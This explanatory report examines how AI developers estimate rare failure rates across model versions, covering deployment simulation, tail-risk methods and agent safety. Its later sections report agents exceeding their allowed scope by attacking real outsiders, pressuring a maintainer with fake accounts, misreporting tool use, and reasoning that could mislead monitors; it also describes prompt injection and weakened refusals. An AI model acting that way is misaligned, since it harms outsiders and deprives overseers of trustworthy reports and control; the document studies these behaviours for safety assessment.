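If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count. With a 1% doubt, 19 million fewer miles count, and with a 20% doubt, the old record counts for almost nothing.

The new version needs 170 million miles, while the old one needed only 69 million with no earlier record to draw on, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the target and has stated no such belief about the new one. The assessor's two stated beliefs together guarantee only a probability of 0.9 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.7, that the new version meets the target. Starting from 0.7 without the old record, the new version would need 194 million miles, so the record saves 24 million. An assessor with separate reasons to be 90% confident in the new version should include them in the calculation.

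Driving the old version further does little to reduce the miles the new version needs. With φ at 0.8, the formula's requirement for the new version never falls below about 160 million miles, however long the old version's clean record. Beyond a certain point, a longer record even raises the requirement, because the old version is then more likely to have been nearly perfect and therefore hard to match.

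If φ is at most 1 − θ (here, 0.1), the method gives no confidence. The new version might be no worse than the old one only in cases where the old one was worse than human drivers. In every other case, it could be enough worse than the old one to miss the human standard. The pessimist can therefore assign zero probability to the new version being safe enough, and Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero, even after a trillion clean miles.

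The same proportions hold for a chatbot with constant traffic if its target is again a hundredth of the rate in the claim. Suppose 60 clean days were just enough for the old version. The new version would need about 17 clean days of its own if φ were 0.99, and about 150 if φ were 0.8. The longer period is nearly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol will have been in ChatGPT.

So a lot depends on φ, and there is little history to estimate it from. OpenAI's notes list six general updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, and the company reversed one of them. If one update in six makes a model worse, φ is about 0.83. With only six updates, though, the true share of bad ones could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The count also includes only faults that OpenAI noticed, and the reversed update made the model more sycophantic, which doesn't necessarily make catastrophes more likely. To justify a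 φ of 0.99 from history alone, a developer would need about 300 updates, none of them worse than the version before.

### Improvements that don't depend on how good the old version was

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows how to avoid these strange results. They arise because φ in the earlier theorem is the assessor's overall confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, before anyone knows how good the old one is. Matching a mediocre predecessor is easier than matching an excellent one, so an overall φ of 0.8 is compatible with a much lower chance of matching an excellent old version. A long clean record suggests that the old version is excellent.

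They propose a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement, that the new version has probability φ of being no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's true failure rate. The clearest case is when engineers add an independent safety monitor to a system and change nothing else. The new version then fails only in situations where the old version would have failed too. Some doubt remains, because the engineers may have made a mistake in the design or the analysis.

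Under this condition, more clean use of the old version always raises confidence in the new one, up to a limit. If the old version's clean record is extremely long, the lowest confidence in the new version after b clean miles of its own is

φ(1 − ε)^b / [φ(1 − ε)^b + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^b].

This is the formula for a single version with φ in place of θ. For example, an assessor might be only 50% confident that a car meets its target but 90% confident that a new safety feature does no harm. Without the old record, the new version would need 273 million clean miles. With a very long old record, it would need 69 million, or none if the assessor were 95% confident in the feature.

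The kind of update therefore matters. Adding a filter to a chatbot without changing its weights might count as an unconditional improvement, but retraining the model to do more would not. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn that changing a vehicle to improve its performance doesn't necessarily make it safer. Most new model versions involve retraining to add capabilities, either alone or combined with improvements like the filter.

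### What can carry over from one version to the next?

Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that software updates, new equipment and new areas can make past crash data a worse guide to the future. A fleet that had proved safer than human drivers could lose that advantage if one update introduced a major safety problem. GPT-4o's update is a good example of this danger outside cars. For common harms, a developer can start the count again after an update, because the new version will rebuild its record in days. Starting again would leave almost no evidence about harms that occur only in rare situations, so for those it matters which earlier evidence still applies after the update.

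One argument for keeping the old record is that successive versions resemble each other, since they come from the same company and often from similar data and methods. Their combined record also gives an upper bound on their average harm rate, weighted by use. If 20 versions had a trillion conversations between them and no catastrophe, that bound would be one catastrophe per 330 billion conversations. But a version with 1% of that traffic could have had a rate a hundred times that bound without anyone knowing, and the next version might have a rate that high and take all the traffic. Resemblance also doesn't help with dangerous abilities that only the new model has.

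Shared safeguards seem to be a firmer link between versions, because if the same filter checks every version's answers, its past success should count for the next version too. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this idea on a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate monitor used laser sensors to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved the network at successive stages of its training and had each version drive the same routes without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the crashes with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds.

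They found that as the driver improved, the unchanged monitor could become less effective. Further training could even make the driver safer but the whole car less safe. Suppose the driver gets into 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres and the monitor prevents a crash in 90 of them, leaving ten crashes. After more training, the driver gets into only 40 such situations, but these are the harder ones and the monitor prevents a crash in only 25, leaving 15 crashes.

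The simulation was simple and the network had little training, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. Similarly, a chatbot's filter might catch the crude instructions an older model would write for an attacker but miss more sophisticated help from a newer one.

Faults that people find in use can also make later versions safer, because developers can add a test for each fault and run it on every new model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch. The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. But testing for an old fault doesn't guarantee that it stays fixed. In October 2026, eighteen months after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI updated GPT-6, and one of its aims was again to make the model less flattering.

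## Can a new model's failure rate be forecast before release?

When a developer replaces a model that has a long record, it can feed the old conversations to the new model and see how the new model replies. OpenAI published a study of this approach in June 2026, and other researchers have developed ways to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in such a replay. Like most of developers' analyses of real conversations, this work counts precursors to serious harm, in this case bad replies such as unsafe advice about self-harm or a false claim to have finished a task.

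### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody was tracking.
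4. Settle the grader's instructions for each behaviour, then count the share of replies that show it. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Developers' usual safety tests use deliberately difficult prompts, so the failure rates they measure don't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Deployment simulation estimates that rate directly because it uses real conversations in the proportions in which they occur.

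Replayed conversations also don't look like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. When GPT-5.2 was asked whether conversations came from real use or from a test, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each of six groups of conventional tests.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing how it behaved in use, and tested the method on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

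### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across the three releases and 20 behaviours, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

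Predicting which behaviours will get worse is a better test of the simulation. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's hard prompts, which cover nine types of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where the models passed every prompt, so the test couldn't register a change.

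However, a developer can't know before release which changes will be large. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Nine of the 13 large changes also come from the releases the researchers studied in hindsight.

The main registered test for GPT-5.4 compared the forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but showed no overall gain (p = 0.66). Its large successes and large failures roughly cancelled out, as these examples show:

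| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

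The first row is the best evidence for the method. The simulation forecast almost exactly the threefold rise in false claims about tools from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Assuming that the new model would behave like the old one would have missed this rise.

The researchers registered these forecasts on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the release, and then made the simulation more realistic. The March forecasts did no better than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.64), and their lead over estimates based on the hard prompts could easily have been chance (p = 0.13).

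The same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half the failures in each set, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true ones.

### Why was one forecast 21 times too low?

In what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, far below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was 35.2, about three times GPT-5.2's.

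An error like this may arise because people said different things to GPT-5.4 than to GPT-5.2, or because the simulation ran GPT-5.4 differently than ChatGPT does. To separate these two causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between that replay and the model's real behaviour must come from the simulation, since the model and the users' messages are the same in both.

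Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the simulation. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software that served real users. They say they have since fixed this. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, because it is easier to fix software than to predict what people will type. But a developer can't be sure it has found all such differences until it has checked a forecast against real use.

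The researchers also found that the automated audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, although nobody had been looking for it. This is some evidence for the method, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, so the result shows little about how well the audit would find a rare one.

Changes in what users typed mattered less for GPT-5.4, but they weren't negligible. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of that variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

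### Missing conversations and rare failures

The sample excludes people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and all traffic from the API and Codex. A forecast that is accurate for the sample may therefore be wrong for the excluded use, in part because people with something to hide might well prefer Temporary Chats. The exclusions did not cause the error on calculator hacking, because the actual rates come from the same restricted traffic.

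The method also replaces only one reply. The user's messages might have been different if the new model had written the earlier replies, and a delusion that grows over weeks won't appear in a single reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but those estimates were for the relatively common behaviours on the list.

The most important limit for serious harm is sample size. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and the researchers acknowledge that it would probably go unseen. At a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. Replaying about 30 million conversations would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

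Auditing real traffic has the same limit. The researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. Assuming their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, they could rule out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 replies. A failure just below that rate would still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

Deployment simulation can help estimate φ, the probability that a new version is no worse than the old one, but only for failures common enough to be counted. It can't reveal dangers that arise from abilities or tools the old model lacked, because users had no reason to ask the old model for things it couldn't do.

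### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Only the developer has recent private conversations, but anyone can download WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they typed.

The OpenAI team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's private reasoning helps a grader recognise dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't see it. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to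 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two members of the team, extended the test to five models and 19 behaviours in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. That isn't surprising, since WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

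These results are good enough for an outsider to spot a behaviour that has become very common. The outsider would still depend on the developer to check the forecast, because only the developer can count how often the behaviour occurred after release.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's work is harder to replay, because each step depends on files, servers and websites that may have changed since. A developer can't safely connect an unreleased model to live systems either, because it might do the damage the test is meant to forecast.

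The OpenAI team used another model to simulate the tools, writing a plausible response whenever the new model ran a command. The researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. They tested the simulator on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees.

As a test of the simulations' realism, GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

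A simulation can look real to a judge and still produce the wrong failure rates, so comparing the rates matters more than judging realism. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in real internal use. But OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and the sample included only runs for which the researchers had the full state of the code.

### Do developers publish their forecasts?

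OpenAI has begun to include such estimates in its system cards, the safety documents it releases with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy before other safeguards acted, and called the method "still experimental". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The published harassment figure fell by 85% between the two cards, but when OpenAI simulated both models in the same way for the July card, it found no significant change. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI made the estimates.

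The July card is more useful for comparing the two models. It forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health (from 0.03% to 0.02%). OpenAI used a lenient statistical test that would flag roughly one in ten unchanged behaviours as changed, and did not correct for testing many behaviours at once.

OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. This shows that the simulation had become quite faithful for typical behaviours, but it doesn't test the earlier forecasts. OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the method had changed too much, and promised to prioritise such checks in future cards. Without the fifth step, a published forecast is unverified.

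The cards also cover coding agents inside OpenAI. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of runs would involve misbehaviour of the second-highest severity, the same as for GPT-5.4. OpenAI forecast more such misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and its monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks. Days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

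### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A replay normally takes one reply from each conversation and records whether it was bad. Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by estimating how likely the model is to fail on it. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe in a single try, but its failure probability for that prompt is one in 10,000.

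Most prompts have a negligible probability of causing a failure, but a few have a much higher one. The more prompts people send, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this risk grows along a regular trend, so developers can use a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the worst to expect among n prompts. They convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), that rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, the highest scores of many distributions grow in a straight line with ln n:

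−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + k ln n.

Undoing the outer logarithm gives

−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−k), with A = e^(−c).

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and then extend it to larger n.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts puts Q(100) at one in a million and Q(1,000) at one in 10,000. Then −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. On the fitted trend, every further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two-thirds again:

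| Prompts | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

If testers took one reply to each of 1,000 prompts from this distribution, they would have only about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. With a million prompts, the chance of seeing at least one would be roughly 70%. If a test of 1,000 prompts produced no failures, testers could conclude from the rule of three only that the average failure rate is below about one in 333. The fitted trend gives a much lower estimate of little more than one in a million.

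The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their largest extrapolations were to about 1,000 times the size of the test.

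The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use, that users don't adapt their prompts to what works, and that the trend continues beyond the range of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't afford to check.

A forecast based on ten prompts is also sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. In the example, if the measured Q(1,000) had been one in 3,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million prompts would have been about one in five instead of one in 15. Forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low about a third of the time in their main experiment on the worst prompt.

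### Measuring rare replies without waiting for them

Measuring a one-in-a-million failure probability by asking the same question repeatedly takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This is quick, but it leaves out other wordings of the same content.

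Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful reply by using a technique called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies often. They then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version:

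estimated failure probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version].

Suppose half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. A test that samples 500 replies from the unsafe version would find about 250 harmful ones, whereas the same number from the original model would probably contain none.

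This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. Testing each request only once can also be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but after 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Small changes in wording could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. This makes it hard to forecast from a fixed set of prompts, because the set has to reflect how people will word their requests as well as what they will ask about. Angell and colleagues could use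 measurements on 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70% quite well, but both groups came from the same rewriting process.

Importance sampling gives an estimate that could be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* instead calculates a lower bound on the failure probability. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible replies form a branching tree. The method searches the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful and adds the exact probability of each harmful branch it finds to a running total. The total can't exceed the true probability, because the branches don't overlap and any harmful ones the search misses could only add to it.

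In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, so the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a harmful reply ran from zero to 5.2%. With the same amount of computing, the new method proved that the probability was at least one in 2.4 million. If ten million people sent that exact prompt, the model would give at least four harmful replies on average.

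A lower bound can prove that a model is not perfectly safe, but not that it is safe enough. The method also handles only one prompt at a time, and its result depends on an automatic check for harmful output, which in this experiment was a list of three ingredients. Both this method and importance sampling need access to the model's internals. The tests used small open models, so it isn't clear how well either method would work on the largest systems.

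### Do small errors predict severe ones?

Mild failures are common and severe ones are rare, so it would be useful to forecast the severe ones from the mild ones. Seismologists do something similar with earthquakes, whose numbers fall at a steady rate as magnitude rises. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the same relationship could predict severe factual errors by language models, though none of these errors is a serious harm in itself.

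Wang gave 10,000 questions to 21 open models and scored the errors up to 4, the top score being for a confident fabrication. The earthquake formula is

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where N(m) is the number of errors of severity m or more. If b is 1, each additional point of severity makes errors ten times rarer, so a model with 1,000 errors of severity 1 or more should have about ten of severity 3 or more.

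Wang fitted the curve to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. Across models, the predicted and actual numbers had a weak rank correlation of 0.44. Only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low.

The slope b was about the same for easy and hard questions, so the predictions were wrong mainly because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. The answers to easy questions gave no way to tell how many more. In the example, if hard questions tripled the errors at every level, there would be 30 severe ones instead of ten, even with the slope exactly right. Wang's predictions were too low, whereas estimating Waymo's serious crashes from milder ones gave numbers that were too high.

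## Does a safe record in chat carry over to autonomous agents?

Most of the use counted so far ended with a person reading a reply. An agent carries out tasks through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system, with few or no human approvals between steps. Agents often run on the same models as chatbots, so years of harmless chat may seem to be evidence that agents are safe too. The serious harm considered here is mainly large-scale damage, such as destroyed records or attacks on other people's computers, but nearly all the studies count dangerous actions that did not cause such damage.

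### What changes when a model can act

A safe record in chat depends on both the model and its users, because a person who gets a bad answer can still ignore it. Suppose that once in a million replies a model writes a command that would wipe a company's files, and that users spot 99 of every 100 such commands before running them. In chat, one reply in 100 million leads to lost files. An agent that runs its own commands without anyone checking them would lose files a hundred times as often, even if the model made the mistake at the same rate.

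An agent also needs access to files, accounts or money to do its job, so its mistakes can do more harm than a wrong paragraph. It reads web pages, emails and code written by strangers, some of whom plant instructions for it to obey, an attack known as prompt injection. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that such attacks succeeded 25.6% of the time on average across four models without extra protection. Because an agent can run for hours, an early mistake can affect hundreds of later steps.

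### Tasks, actions and unattended hours

A request to tidy up a customer database might be a single conversation, but it could take an agent 500 actions. If each action has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one in the whole task is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500 = 0.5%,

or about one task in 200. The same error rate gives very different risks for tasks of different lengths:

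| Actions in the task | Chance of a harmful error | Affected tasks per million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.004% | 40 |
| 50 | 0.05% | 500 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 49,000 |

Bringing the risk of a harmful error in a 500-action task down to one in 100,000 would require an error rate of one in 50 million per action. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 150 million actions without a harmful error, or 300,000 tasks.

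This arithmetic treats actions as independent and equally risky, which suits slips such as deleting the wrong file. If an agent starts from a wrong plan, most of its later actions may be wrong too, so the task is a better unit than the action. Unattended hours are a better unit for damage that grows until somebody notices, as when an agent keeps spending money. But a faster model does more in an hour, so hours from different models aren't equivalent.

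Developers can't always measure deployment volume in the best unit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent's session, so it can count the actions of its business customers' agents but not their tasks. Long tasks also contribute more actions to a random sample than short ones do, so the sample doesn't represent the typical task.

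### The same request with and without tools

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses it as an agent. Pan and colleagues gave Meta's small Llama 3.1-8B model the same user requests in both settings. As an agent, it also received a description of its role, a list of tools and instructions for using them. It refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

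Most of the change seems to come from the format of the tool list, which agents usually receive in a structured, machine-readable form. Pan and colleagues scored how strongly each request activated the model's internal refusal signal. In chat, a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one 93% of the time. The figure fell to 74% with the full agent instructions, but rose back to 89% when the tool list was rewritten as ordinary text. It was 92% with a chat prompt of similar length and no tools, so length wasn't the main cause. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use may teach models to treat the structured format as a cue to act.

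Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models on requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: one for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to check the models' tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as changing a record without authorisation. The design follows an earlier 2026 study by Cartagena and Teixeira, which also found that requests refused in chat could lead to unsafe tool calls.

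The models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Of the requests each model had refused, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate. It refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, and 52% of those led to an unsafe tool call, so it failed this way on about 39% of all the harmful requests.

Command R had the best result because it rarely used its tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A company that got the model to use its tools more might lose that advantage.

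Gupta and colleagues also built on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in their internal activity. A weaker signal along this direction predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models. But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only some of them, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

Two other studies found that tools weaken refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with tools still largely recognise harmful requests but refuse them less reliably. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found weaker refusals on three benchmarks in models that handle images as well as text, including proprietary ones. Showing the model the original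 request and image again before its final answer partly restored its refusals.

Adding tools should therefore count as a model update. However, these results don't show how often agents cause harm in real use, because the requests were deliberately harmful, many of the models were small, and Gupta and colleagues' agents had no memory or planning.

### How people use agents

Anthropic's February study examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its API. About 73% seemed to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so the true share of supervised calls is probably lower. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the work and often undo it.

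People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, newer users let the agent act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible for code, but when an action is irreversible, a person may step in too late.

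A turn, the stretch of work before the agent stops, typically lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. If 999 turns lasted 45 seconds each and one lasted 45 minutes, the long turn would be 0.1% of the turns but nearly 6% of the working time. Counting turns would therefore give little weight to the least supervised work.

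Use has kept growing. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that users now spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Neither study counted serious harms, but there are documented cases of agents acting against outsiders. Anthropic (2026) describes one in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

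Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in hacking exercises whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of exercises in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of records containing the fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Three cases in 141,000 records is a rate of one in 47,000, more than 2,500 times the rate of four in 481 million. The larger search was useful for finding missed cases, but in most of its records the model had no chance to break into anything.

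### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers and stopped the exercise within about an hour.

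In ten of the runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

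Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%, but they weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. The 21% rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the public can't get the model in that configuration and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means.

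In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then replayed the incident with simulated tools. They started just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, using the summary of its own work that it would resume from. To this summary they added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

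Asking a model directly whether an attack would hurt someone is a form of chat, and Mythos 5 often answered correctly. A million such answers would have made an excellent chat record, but they would not have shown what the model did in the middle of a long task. Five other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, although the result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

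In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, frequently with invalid arguments. For example, it cited a project file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. Such claims became more common as the task went on, so the risk per action may not be constant within a task. They can also lower the probability of detection. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's automated monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

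To see whether the behaviour was a one-off, they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
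| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
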